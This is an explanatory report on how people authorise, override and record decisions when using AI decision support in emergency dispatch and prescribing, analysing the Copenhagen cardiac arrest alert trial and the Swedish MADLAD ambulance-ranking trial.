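# Human authorisation and override records for AI decision support in emergency dispatch and clinical care

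## How an advisory system works: recommendation, decision and record

Decision support is software that gives a professional information or a recommendation about a particular case. Ambulance dispatch centres use it to judge how urgently a caller needs help, and hospitals use it to check prescriptions, read scans and suggest diagnoses. Some systems follow fixed rules written by clinicians, such as a rule to show a warning whenever two particular drugs are prescribed together. Others use machine learning, in which a program derives statistical rules from past cases.

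Many of these systems are advisory, meaning that their recommendations, scores or alerts have no effect until a person acts on them. The authoriser is the person who commits the decision and answers for it. Committing a decision means entering it so that it takes effect, for example by sending an ambulance or signing a prescription. An override occurs when the authoriser departs from the recommendation or dismisses an alert. The override record stores what the software recommended, what the authoriser decided, who the authoriser was, when it happened and what reason they gave.

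Few studies of emergency dispatch have tested whether a trained person does better with a good program than without one. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, and they showed no consistent improvement in dispatch.

### From an emergency call to an ambulance

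Triage means sorting patients or callers by how urgently they need help. Telephone triage has three steps: identifying the event, assessing what the caller needs and prioritising the response (Holmström, Blomberg and colleagues, 2025, *Difficult calls to emergency medical dispatch centres*). The person triaging cannot see the patient and often knows little about them.

Dispatch centres divide the work in different ways. A call-taker answers the call and questions the caller. A dispatch nurse is a registered nurse who carries out the triage. In some Swedish regions nurses answer the calls themselves, while in others they support call-takers from other professions. An ambulance dispatcher tracks and sends the vehicles. *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework* (Böbel, Verhoeven and colleagues, 2025) describes the same split in Copenhagen between "medical dispatchers", who are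 nurses and paramedics, and "technical dispatchers", who handle the vehicles.

Suppose a woman in Uppsala, Sweden, rings the emergency number because her father is dizzy and has vomited. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the dispatch centre there would handle the call. Two or three dispatch nurses and one ambulance dispatcher are on duty at any hour. A nurse takes the call and works through questions on a screen. Rule-based software then produces a priority: an ambulance with lights and sirens, an ambulance without them, or a referral to other care. The nurse gives the father the middle priority.

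Another patient with the same priority is already waiting, and only one ambulance is free. The ambulance dispatcher ticks both patients on the screen and presses a button. A machine-learning model then takes in each patient's age, sex and location, the answers the nurse recorded and the words in the nurse's free-text notes, 2,367 variables in all. From these it estimates four probabilities:

- that the ambulance crew will find something abnormal in their first assessment
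- that they will drive to hospital with lights and sirens
- that they will have to give treatment
- that the patient will enter hospital within 72 hours or die within 30 days

The model calculates each patient's risk score by adding four weighted inputs, with the most weight on the crew's first findings. A mark appears beside the patient with the higher score, in red if the model's confidence is high and orange if it is low.

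The dispatcher can click on the mark for more detail, then confers with the nurses who took the two calls and sends the ambulance to one of the patients. Sending it commits the decision, and until then anyone in the room can change their mind freely. The server keeps the scores and the dispatch log shows which patient got the ambulance, so an investigator can later compare the two to see whether the dispatcher followed the mark.

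### From a prescription to an alert

With a prescription the order is reversed, because the prescriber chooses a drug before the software responds. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a simulated system that worked like many real ones. The prescriber enters a medicine, and the software checks it against the patient's other drugs, conditions and allergies. If it detects a problem, it shows an alert with a general warning, then the details and a link to a standard drug handbook. The prescriber can remove the medicine, or give a reason to override the alert and then prescribe the medicine anyway. Prescribing it commits the decision, and the stated reason goes into the record.

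When the software detects no problem, it shows the prescriber no alert. The absence of an alert is also a kind of advice, since a busy doctor will tend to read it as "safe", but the doctor has nothing to accept or dismiss, so nothing can count as an override.

### Four arrangements, and who decides in each

Engineers rank automation by how much the machine does without a person. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reprints a ten-level scale adapted from the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it acts and ignores the human. Four arrangements from the middle of the scale matter most in dispatch and clinical care.

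1. Advice shown to a person who decides. The software suggests something and the person enters a decision. The Uppsala risk mark and the prescription alert both work this way.
2. A default that takes effect unless stopped. The software announces what it will do, and a person has a limited time to veto it.
3. Approval before action. The software prepares the action and waits. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives the example of a hospital model that makes a preliminary finding on whether a patient qualifies for emergency care. A nurse then approves or overrides the finding before anything happens.
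4. Review after action. The software acts, and a person looks at the result later.

A simple way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing, perhaps because they are on the telephone. Where the software only shows advice, or waits for approval, the ambulance stays in its bay and the prescription stays unsigned. Under a default, the ambulance leaves. Inattention then has the same effect as consent, and the two look identical in the record. Under review after action the ambulance has already left, and while the reviewer may be able to recall it, the minutes are gone. So only shown advice and prior approval leave the decision with a person. (Waiting for a person costs time, of course, and in an emergency that can be a respectable argument for a default. It is an argument for letting the software decide, though, and people should make it as such.)

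In an advisory system, a person formally makes the decision. Legal definitions of human oversight vary, and the formal right to decide may mean little if a person can approve a recommendation with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* casts doubt on whether "they advise HCPs [health care professionals] who then make decisions" accurately describes how AI systems will work in practice, partly because of concerns about the accuracy of the advice and partly because of what people do with it.

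### Measuring the accuracy of advice

In this example, which uses invented numbers, software listens to 1,000 emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping. Ten of the calls are about an actual cardiac arrest.

| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| No alert | 2 | 966 | 968 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects (8 of 10, or 80%). Specificity is the share of the other calls for which it gives no alert (966 of 990, or about 98%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true cases (8 of 32, or 25%).

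The sensitivity and specificity both sound good, yet three in four alerts are false because cardiac arrest is rare. Even a small error rate across 990 ordinary calls produces more false alerts than the ten real cases can produce true ones. If 100 of the 1,000 calls were cardiac arrests, the same software would give about 80 true alerts and 22 false ones, raising its positive predictive value to 78%. A developer who quotes only sensitivity and specificity therefore hasn't told a dispatcher how often alerts are correct.

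The same measures are more useful when applied to people working with software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which radiologists read mammograms with or without AI support. The AI improved sensitivity, which was 80.5% with it and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% either way. The paper also reviews a trial of open-ended diagnosis in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model by itself scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 had access to accurate advice, but their answers mostly did not reflect it.

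### Too much trust, too little, and too many alerts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). Most of the research comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and began with aircraft and industrial plants.

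The psychologist Linda Skitka ran some of the early experiments with NASA's Ames Research Center. In one, which she reports in *Automation*, 80 students performed a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that told them when to respond, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. On six events the aid stayed silent. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, below its actual 94%. It seems that people can follow a machine's instruction even when they doubt its general reliability.

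The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84. The benefit of the advice can outweigh the harm from automation bias.

Lyell and colleagues found the same pattern in prescribing, with larger effects. They gave 120 medical students nine cases, each containing one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases without alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. When the software missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, the students missed the dangerous drug in 78% of cases and left out the safe one in 64%. The researchers had told them to double-check alerts against the handbook, which they could open with one click, but this instruction was not enough to prevent the errors. Experienced prescribers might do better.

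Under-reliance, the opposite failure, is when people do not use automated advice that is right. The GPT-4 result may be an example, though the doctors may also have prompted the model badly. The human-factors literature calls under-reliance "disuse", and Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance "misuse". Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, note that operators often show both. Fixing one can easily worsen the other. For example, warning people that the software makes mistakes may lead them to ignore it when it is right.

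Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts after many that were wrong or irrelevant. The idea derives from "alarm fatigue", which, according to *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, researchers observed in aviation and nuclear settings with many false alarms. People may receive more alerts than they have time to sort, or they may respond less to an alert the more often they see it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who typically received over 4,000 reminders a year. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. But newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over the following months. These results favour the overload explanation and suggest that removing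 useless alerts would help more than redesigning old ones to look new.

### Why an override rate is not enough

The override rate is the share of recommendations that people do not follow. It is easy to compute, and managers and regulators may treat it as a measure of oversight. Ancker and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, and add that the overrides were frequently justified.

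In the invented table, 24 of the 32 alerts are false. A perfect dispatcher would override only those 24, for an override rate of 75%. A dispatcher who dismissed 24 alerts at random would have the same rate but would, on average, dismiss six of the eight real cardiac arrests.

A low override rate is also hard to interpret. When the advice is nearly always right, people who check it will nearly always follow it, and so will people who have stopped checking. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reported an unusually low rate in an emergency department, and the possible explanations included local working conditions and the design of the software. Override rates also leave out the two cardiac arrests that triggered no alert, because there was no recommendation to override.

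Testing whether oversight works requires finding out which recommendations were right and whether people mainly override the wrong ones. This takes outcome data as well as a log of users' responses. Another method is to plant known errors and count how many of them people catch, as studies by Skitka and by Lyell and colleagues did.

### What the human is for

Keeping a person in charge makes sense only if the person contributes something. Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, surveyed 497 members of the German public about AI support for doctors who advise ambulance crews by video link. In written answers, respondents consistently wanted the doctor to make all final decisions. The sample was self-selected and well educated, so it is weak evidence of what Germans think generally. However, the answers contain three expectations,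 each of which can be turned into a question about any advisory system.

Respondents wanted doctors to evaluate the software's suggestions critically, but the experiments above give reason to doubt that doctors do this automatically. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough without the knowledge, mental capacity, authority and opportunity to intervene.

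The person may add knowledge that the system lacks. Respondents spoke of intuition and of reading the surroundings, but dispatch offers plainer examples. An Uppsala dispatcher may know that one patient is lying outdoors in the cold, or that the other already has a nurse with them. In one call analysed by Holmström and colleagues, a caller with limited Swedish said that a neighbour was taking a breath only every 20 minutes. The nurse kept asking questions and eventually sent an ambulance without lights and sirens. A program relying on the literal words might have treated the neighbour as dying.

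Respondents wanted the doctor to be accountable for the decision, but some also saw a risk in this. A doctor who must justify every departure from the software's advice may find it safer to agree with it, and would then be less likely to catch its errors.

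## Copenhagen: a trial of cardiac arrest alerts for emergency dispatchers

In a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest during the call can send the right vehicles and teach the caller cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which means pressing hard on the chest to keep blood moving. Dispatchers in Copenhagen were missing about a quarter of arrests, so the city's emergency medical service ran a randomised trial of software that analyses each call as it happens and warns the dispatcher of a possible arrest.

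### How the alert works

Copenhagen's dispatch centre serves 1.8 million people. The medical dispatchers who answer its emergency (112) calls have six weeks of extra training. About 1% of calls are for cardiac arrests. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) estimate that each of the roughly 65 dispatchers handles only 10 to 20 arrests a year. Two of the trial's authors co-wrote that paper, *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, which assesses the system.

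The software comes from Corti, a Danish company. Its American work included a pilot in Seattle, described in *Artificial intelligence detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. One model transcribes the call. Every second, a second model uses the full transcript so far to estimate how likely it is that the call concerns a cardiac arrest.

Suppose a man rings because his wife has collapsed. The dispatcher asks whether she is conscious, he says no, and the estimated probability of cardiac arrest rises. He adds that her lips are blue, and the probability passes a threshold that the developers set in advance. The words "Suspect cardiac arrest" then appear on the dispatcher's main screen, but nothing else happens unless the dispatcher acts.

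The model analyses only words. An earlier version also used background sounds, because many patients gasp after their heart stops, which is a strong sign of an arrest. But passing buses and scraping chairs made similar noises and set off false alerts, so the developers removed sound from the analysis.

According to Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, the centre's protocol requires dispatchers who receive an alert to ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. They may then disregard the alert if they think it is false. If they accept it, they send an ambulance and a second vehicle with a physician. The screen doesn't show which phrases triggered the alert or how confident the model is, and it never indicates that a call is not an arrest.

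### What the trial found

*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier test of the model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, 918 of which concerned cardiac arrests. The model detected 84.1% of the arrests, while the dispatchers who took the calls had recognised 72.5%. Its median detection time was 44 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for the dispatchers.

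Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues then tested whether dispatchers did better with the alerts (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). Between September 2018 and December 2019 the model processed 169,049 calls, about three-quarters of those the centre received, because the servers were too small for the load and kept going down. For 5,242 calls that the model flagged as suspected arrests, a computer randomly assigned the alert to be shown or suppressed.

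The researchers later checked these calls against the national cardiac arrest registry. They removed false alerts, repeat calls, calls from the police and calls in which someone had already started CPR. That left 654 confirmed arrests. Auditors who did not know which dispatchers had seen an alert listened to the recordings and noted when, if ever, the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed | P value |
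|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 | |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | .15 |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes | .90 |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | .47 |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes | .82 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The P value of .15 means that if alerts had no effect on recognition, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The alerts also made little difference to dispatchers' speed. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert they could see, and 22 seconds after a suppressed alert would have appeared.

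The CPR figures suggest that failure to recognise arrests was not the main obstacle to resuscitation. Dispatchers who saw alerts missed 22 arrests but gave no CPR instructions in 112 calls, so in at least 90 calls they knew about the arrest and still gave none. They may often have had a good reason, since some callers could not reach the patient and more than a quarter worked in health care. Still, an alert that says only "Suspect cardiac arrest" does not help in these calls. *Race against time* (Byrsell, 2024), a Swedish doctoral thesis, supports this. It estimates that recognising every arrest within 60 seconds would have saved about 25 more lives in the calls studied, while starting chest compressions within 90 seconds would have saved about 73 more.

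### The price of obeying every alert

Across all the calls it processed, the model had a sensitivity of 85.0%, against 77.5% for the dispatchers. Its positive predictive value was much lower, at 17.8% against 55.8%, so more than four in five of its alerts were false.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had followed every alert, including the suppressed ones. The dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 that they missed with an alert on the screen and 32 that they missed without one. They would also have sent 1,519 more full cardiac arrest responses to patients who were not in cardiac arrest, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised.

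There were 4,283 false alerts, but according to the paper, nearly two-thirds of those patients got the full response anyway. The number of ambulances driving with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%, or about three a day. That increase seems reasonable for a service with ambulances to spare, but if ambulances are already short, each extra response makes another patient wait longer. The trial did not measure the harm from such waits. The paper also gives no figure for the extra work of the physicians' vehicles, which are presumably scarcer than ambulances. Recognising 54 arrests would not have saved 54 lives, since fewer than one in ten people generally survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital.

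A dispatcher looking at a single alert faces worse odds than the 17.8% suggests. Most true alerts concern arrests that the dispatcher recognises anyway. The alert can change the outcome only when the dispatcher has heard the same call and disagrees with it, and in those calls there were 54 arrests against 1,519 false alerts. So when a dispatcher and the model disagreed in this way, the model was right about 3% of the time. (This is a rough figure, because some of the 54 may have got a full response for another reason.)

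Ignoring these alerts was therefore the correct guess about 97 times in 100. It was not necessarily the right decision, because a missed arrest is much worse than a wasted journey, but it is hard to call the dispatchers unreasonable. It would be harder to defend ignoring an alert without asking again about consciousness and breathing, which takes a few seconds and does not commit the dispatcher to any further action.

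Some of the false alerts were also more reasonable than the label implies. For *When the machine is wrong*, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) had auditors examine the model's errors from the trial period. In 28% of the false alerts, the caller had reported an unconscious patient. In another 13%, the patient showed irreversible signs of death, so the heart had stopped but CPR could no longer help.

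The service chose to favour sensitivity because it judged a missed arrest far more harmful than a false alert, though Zicari and colleagues could find no justification for the exact balance it struck between the two. Developers can adjust how readily such a model flags a suspected arrest, as M3 India's *Machine learning can support dispatchers* (2021) notes in its summary of the Swedish research on a similar model. A higher threshold would give fewer false alerts but miss more arrests.

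Zicari and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring dispatchers to act on the model's alerts. They argue that the model detects more arrests than dispatchers do, so more people will die overall if dispatchers can ignore it. The 2014 calls give this argument some support: the model detected 117 arrests that dispatchers had missed, and dispatchers recognised only 10 that the model missed. But the argument doesn't account for dispatchers' greater skill at ruling arrests out. Their specificity was 99.6% in the trial period and the model's was 97.4%, a difference of several thousand calls. If dispatchers had to act on every alert, a service would lose the benefit of that skill on those calls, and the software would in effect be sending the ambulances.

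### Why the alerts made so little difference

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. In hindsight, they thought they should have given dispatchers more training. The lead researcher had introduced the system at four one-hour staff meetings, followed by a month's pilot in which dispatchers saw every alert. Amann and colleagues wrote that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted on the system's alert", and suggested that the dispatchers distrusted a system that gave so many false alerts and no explanations.

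The recognition figures do not support such a strong claim. Dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert, but they could have done so either by paying attention to the alerts or by ignoring most of them and identifying the arrests themselves.

A better explanation for the recognition result is that dispatchers had little room to improve. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, based on the gap between the model and the dispatchers in 2014. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect compliance could have added only 9.5 points, less than the gain the trial was designed to detect.

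The 2014 gap was misleading because it covered all arrests, while the trial included only those that the model detected. Dispatchers had always been better at recognising these. In 2014 they recognised 655 of the 772 arrests that the model detected, or 85%, so alerts could add at most 15 points. A 10-point gain would have required the alerts to help dispatchers recognise two-thirds of the arrests they otherwise missed.

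The trial does not rule out a smaller benefit. A 95% confidence interval calculated from its counts runs from 1.6 percentage points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better. At the top of that range, alerts would prevent about seven in ten of the misses. To have the same 95% chance of detecting a halving of misses, the trial would have needed about 750 confirmed arrests in each group by the standard formula, more than twice as many as it had.

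The trial may also have improved dispatchers' performance on calls without alerts. The same dispatchers took calls in both groups, so they could have learned from the alerts they saw, as Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge. Or they may have been thinking about cardiac arrest more. The investigators had foreseen this, and the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, lists among its questions whether any improvement would come from the alerts or from the dispatchers' "increased focus".

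None of this explains why the alerts failed to make dispatchers faster, even though the model identified cardiac arrests on average about 20 seconds before they did. Here the paper's explanation, that dispatchers did not trust the alerts, is more convincing, because dispatchers who trusted them would presumably have acted sooner. Alternatively, dispatchers may have responded to the alerts, but repeating the two questions may have taken about as long as reaching the answer unaided.

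Alert fatigue is another possible explanation, and Zicari and colleagues name it as a risk. It seems unlikely that dispatchers had too many alerts to deal with. They saw 2,581 during the trial, which is about 40 each over 16 months, or one every 12 days. The New York clinicians studied by Ancker and colleagues received far more. But about 33 of each dispatcher's 40 alerts were false, and that may be enough to teach dispatchers not to take alerts seriously. Dispatchers also had no structured way of hearing back from ambulance crews, so a dispatcher who wrongly ignored an alert might never have found out.

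The trial provides no evidence about arrests that the model missed, since these produced no alert to show or suppress. In the 2023 analysis, callers described a completely different condition in 31% of the missed arrests and reported normal breathing in 28%, and auditors identified language barriers in 23%. These difficulties affect human dispatchers too. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, found that gasping was among the most frequently reported barriers to recognition, because callers and dispatchers often mistake it for normal breathing. A model that works only from the caller's words will tend to make the same mistake, so its second opinion is less independent than its accuracy might suggest.

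### Evidence since the trial

Copenhagen put the system into routine use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial's results appeared. There was some case for this, since the trial found no harm to recognition of cardiac arrest and could have missed a modest benefit, but a service that required proof of benefit before deployment would not have had it.

Swedish research on the same kind of system has mostly compared the model with dispatchers, without testing the two together. In Byrsell's study of 851 arrest calls, a model trained on Swedish speech recognised 86% of arrests and dispatchers recognised 84%. The main difference was speed, with the model taking a median of 72 seconds and dispatchers 94. The Copenhagen model was also faster than dispatchers, but they did not benefit from its speed.

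The same thesis describes a change in Sweden that did seem to help, in which dispatchers received training and a new decision support system, STEP, to replace one that relied on fixed criteria. They gave CPR instructions leading to chest compressions in 75% of arrest calls, up from 61%, and the median time to the first compression fell from 240 seconds to 200. But ambulances left later, at a median of 110 seconds instead of 88. The comparison was not randomised and cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the training, but it suggests that helping dispatchers with the whole call may achieve more than warning them about one diagnosis.

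Randomised evidence is still scarce. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of arrest recognition, and only the Copenhagen trial was randomised. The dispatch review by Lee and colleagues covered 18 studies, including two randomised trials, the Copenhagen one and the Swedish test of risk scores for choosing who gets the next ambulance. They rated the Copenhagen trial as having "some concerns" about bias and the Swedish one as having a high risk of it. Eleven of the 18 studies developed a new model from past data, and none of those tested its model on independent data from elsewhere. Accuracy on past calls is a poor substitute for a trial. The Copenhagen model was as accurate in live use as it had been on recordings, but dispatchers still did no better with it.

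### What the records show about an ignored alert

The trial stored the exact time of every alert, shown or suppressed, and the centre recorded every call. An investigator can therefore establish that an alert appeared 80 seconds into a call and that the dispatcher did not send a cardiac arrest response, but not why. Blomberg and colleagues do not describe any way for dispatchers to enter a reason for ignoring an alert or to mark one as seen. The registration, which Syfrah (2020) also reproduces, lists four outcomes: recognition, CPR instructions and the time to each.

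Dispatchers missed 22 arrests with an alert on the screen, and their reasons may have differed. One dispatcher may never have noticed the alert. Another may have asked again about breathing and received a wrong answer, and a third may have dismissed the alert because the last five were false. A more conspicuous alert would help only the first. The recordings could partly show what happened, since an auditor who knows the time of the alert can hear whether the dispatcher then repeated the two questions. The published results do not include this analysis. The researchers also chose not to compare individual dispatchers, partly to protect their cooperation.

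It is unclear whether dispatchers must give a reason for ignoring an alert. Zicari and colleagues write in one place that a dispatcher who ignores a true alert will have to provide a rationale, and in another that it is uncertain whether dispatchers must justify departing from the advice. Amann and colleagues argue that a dispatcher who sees no explanation for an alert has no information for making or justifying a decision, and they suggest highlighting the phrases that triggered it. Highlighting might well help, but they overlook what the dispatcher hears on the call. A dispatcher can write "caller says she is talking and breathing normally" without knowing how the model works, and an investigator would need that kind of reason.

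Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatch centres document the software's outputs, any overrides and the final decisions in a form that others can audit. Dispatchers should not have to type a justification while coaching a caller through CPR, so in Copenhagen they would have to make the entry after the call. This would add little work, because each dispatcher would see about one alert every 12 days, or one every six days if the centre showed them all.

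## Sweden: a trial of risk scores for choosing who gets the next ambulance

Dispatchers in the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland must choose between patients when several are waiting and one ambulance comes free. A nurse has already decided that each patient needs an ambulance, so the dispatchers only decide who gets one first. Bad advice makes the sicker patient wait longer but doesn't use up any extra ambulances, unlike in Copenhagen, where dispatchers who trusted a false alert could waste an ambulance journey.

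Spangler and colleagues ran a randomised trial, MADLAD, to find out whether the risk mark on the dispatcher's screen improves this choice.

### How the tool ranks patients

The queue consists mostly of patients with priority 2, meaning an ambulance without lights and sirens, because dispatchers usually keep one ambulance back for the next priority 1 call. According to slides from Sjukvårdens Larmcentral (2025), the public dispatch service that runs both centres, staff should reassess patients at the upper level of priority 2, called 2A, after 30 minutes and those at the lower level, 2B, after an hour. Patients in the trial had a median age of 77 and waited a median of 45 minutes before an ambulance set out.

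These patients are hard to rank by telephone because many have vague symptoms and the nurses have already put them all in much the same category. Spangler, a developer at the dispatch service, had worked on the problem for years, at first in a project that Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, funded from 2017 to 2020. Vinnova's summary, *EMDAI*, notes that the team redesigned the tool after studying how the dispatch centre worked.

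*A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) compared an early version of the scores with the priorities nurses had given in past cases. It used the c-index, which is the proportion of pairs, each with one patient who had a bad outcome and one who did not, in which the score ranks the first patient higher. Guessing gives 0.5. The nurses' priorities achieved between 0.51 and 0.66, depending on the outcome, and the model's scores between 0.70 and 0.79. This comparison favours the model, because the developers had trained it to predict those outcomes, such as admission to hospital, while the nurses were judging how quickly someone needed an ambulance. The version in the trial achieved between 0.58 and 0.75, but its task was harder because all the patients had low priority.

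That version predicts four outcomes and weights them 4:2:1:1. The following example uses invented probabilities for two patients.

| Predicted outcome | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's first assessment is abnormal | 4 | 30% | 15% |
| Transport with lights and sirens | 2 | 5% | 10% |
| Treatment by the ambulance crew | 1 | 60% | 80% |
| Hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days | 1 | 50% | 70% |
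| Weighted sum | | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Patient A gets the mark, even though patient B is more likely to have three of the four outcomes. A dispatcher who chose B might be giving more weight to treatment and admission than the developers did, rather than misjudging the risks.

Dispatchers had to confer with the nurses whether or not the mark was visible, so the trial compared discussion plus advice with discussion alone. The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)*, describes staff as "encouraged but not required to comply" with the ranking.

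### What the trial found

The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024, and Västmanland joined for the last six months. Each time a dispatcher pressed the button to compare waiting patients, the server stored the patients' scores and randomly showed or withheld the mark.

Dispatchers were supposed to leave out any situation in which something other than the patients' medical condition would decide who got the ambulance, such as when one patient was much closer to it, was lying outdoors in the cold, or already had health care staff with them. They also left out patients whose calls had come in more than 30 minutes apart.

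The researchers judged which patient had needed the ambulance most using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), calculated from the ambulance crew's first measurements. This standard score combines vital signs such as breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure and temperature on a scale from 0 to 21, and a higher score means a greater risk of deterioration. A choice was correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, and ties counted as correct.

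The analysis covered 1,245 situations and 2,764 patients.

| Who chooses | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the mark | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the mark | 68.3% |
| The mark, always followed (calculated) | 72.2% |

The odds of a correct choice were 28% higher for dispatchers with the mark than for those without it (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). In a hundred such situations, dispatchers with the tool would send the ambulance to the sicker patient about six more times. That gain is small in absolute terms, but dispatchers without the tool made only about seven more correct choices per hundred than random choice would.

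The tool also seems to have made decisions faster. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the mark and 202 seconds without it, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. They take the difference as a sign of efficiency, and it may well be one, but shorter conversations could also mean that the nurses had less say. The paper doesn't report what the dispatchers and nurses discussed.

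The trial used NEWS, which measures how ill patients were when the crew arrived, to test whether the ambulance went to the right person. It did not test whether arriving earlier improved anyone's health.

### What the overrides were worth

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the marked patient in 80.9% of situations and overrode the mark in the other 19.1%. They made the correct choice 68.3% of the time, but would have made it 72.2% of the time if they had always followed the mark.

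To work out how much worse, start with the cases in which dispatchers followed the mark. There, they and the model chose the same patient, so they were right exactly as often as the model. Any difference between the team's accuracy and the model's must come from the cases they overrode:

*team accuracy = model accuracy + override rate × (human accuracy − model accuracy on the overridden cases)*

With the trial's figures, this becomes:

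*68.3% = 72.2% + 19.1% × (human accuracy − model accuracy on the overridden cases)*

The difference in brackets is −3.9 divided by 0.191, or about −20 percentage points. When dispatchers overrode the mark, they chose the sicker patient about 20 points less often than the model did. They overrode it about 126 times in 660 situations, and made about 26 fewer correct choices than if they had always followed it. The estimate is imprecise because there were few overrides, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 4 to 36 points.

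At least three-quarters of the situations involved only two patients. When dispatchers overrode the model in these situations, they chose one patient and the model chose the other, so the average of their accuracy rates must equal that of a coin toss, which is about 56% here because of the ties. If all the overrides involved only two patients, the model was right in about 66% of them and the dispatchers in about 46%.

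The formula also shows that people can improve on a model that is more accurate than they are overall, as long as they are more accurate than the model in the cases they override. This could happen if they override only when they have important information that the model lacks. Researchers can use the control group to check whether the dispatchers were selective in this way.

When dispatchers could not see the mark, they disagreed with the model's top choice of patient in 46.0% of situations. When they could see it, they disagreed in 19.1%. The mark apparently led them to accept the model's choice in a bit more than half of the situations where they would otherwise have disagreed, and they overrode it in the rest. If they had overridden it where they had good grounds, the model's advantage should have been smaller in those situations. But accepting the model's choice gained about 22 correct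 choices per hundred, and overriding it lost about 20 per hundred. These figures suggest that dispatchers were no better than chance at deciding which marks to override, though the margins of error are wide enough that some selectivity could have gone undetected.

Dispatchers in Copenhagen were usually right when they disagreed with an alert, whereas the Swedish dispatchers were usually wrong when they rejected the advice, at least by the trial's measure. The Swedish dispatchers still followed the advice much more often than they rejected it. A service can't know in advance whether its dispatchers' overrides will usually be right, and it can't learn this from the override rate.

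The estimate of 20 points applies only to disagreements about how ill the patients were, because the dispatchers had already removed the situations in which they had the clearest reasons to depart from the mark. Those situations would come back in everyday use, and dispatchers would need to be free to act on what they know, so the results do not imply that the Swedish centres should ban overrides.

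### Red marks and orange marks

In principle, dispatchers could use the colour of the mark to decide when to override, deferring to it when it was red (high confidence) and relying more on their own judgement when it was orange (low confidence).

| | Red mark | Orange mark |
|---|---|---|
| Share of situations | 43% | 57% |
| Dispatchers followed the mark | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| Correct if always followed | 78.5% | 67.4% |
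| Overrides | about 52 | about 74 |
| Net correct choices lost by overriding | about 23 | about 3 |

The second and third rows come from Spangler and colleagues, and the others are calculated from their percentages. The colours were informative, since red marks were right 11 percentage points more often than the others. But dispatchers followed the marks at almost the same rate whatever their colour, and the difference of 1.4 percentage points was not statistically significant.

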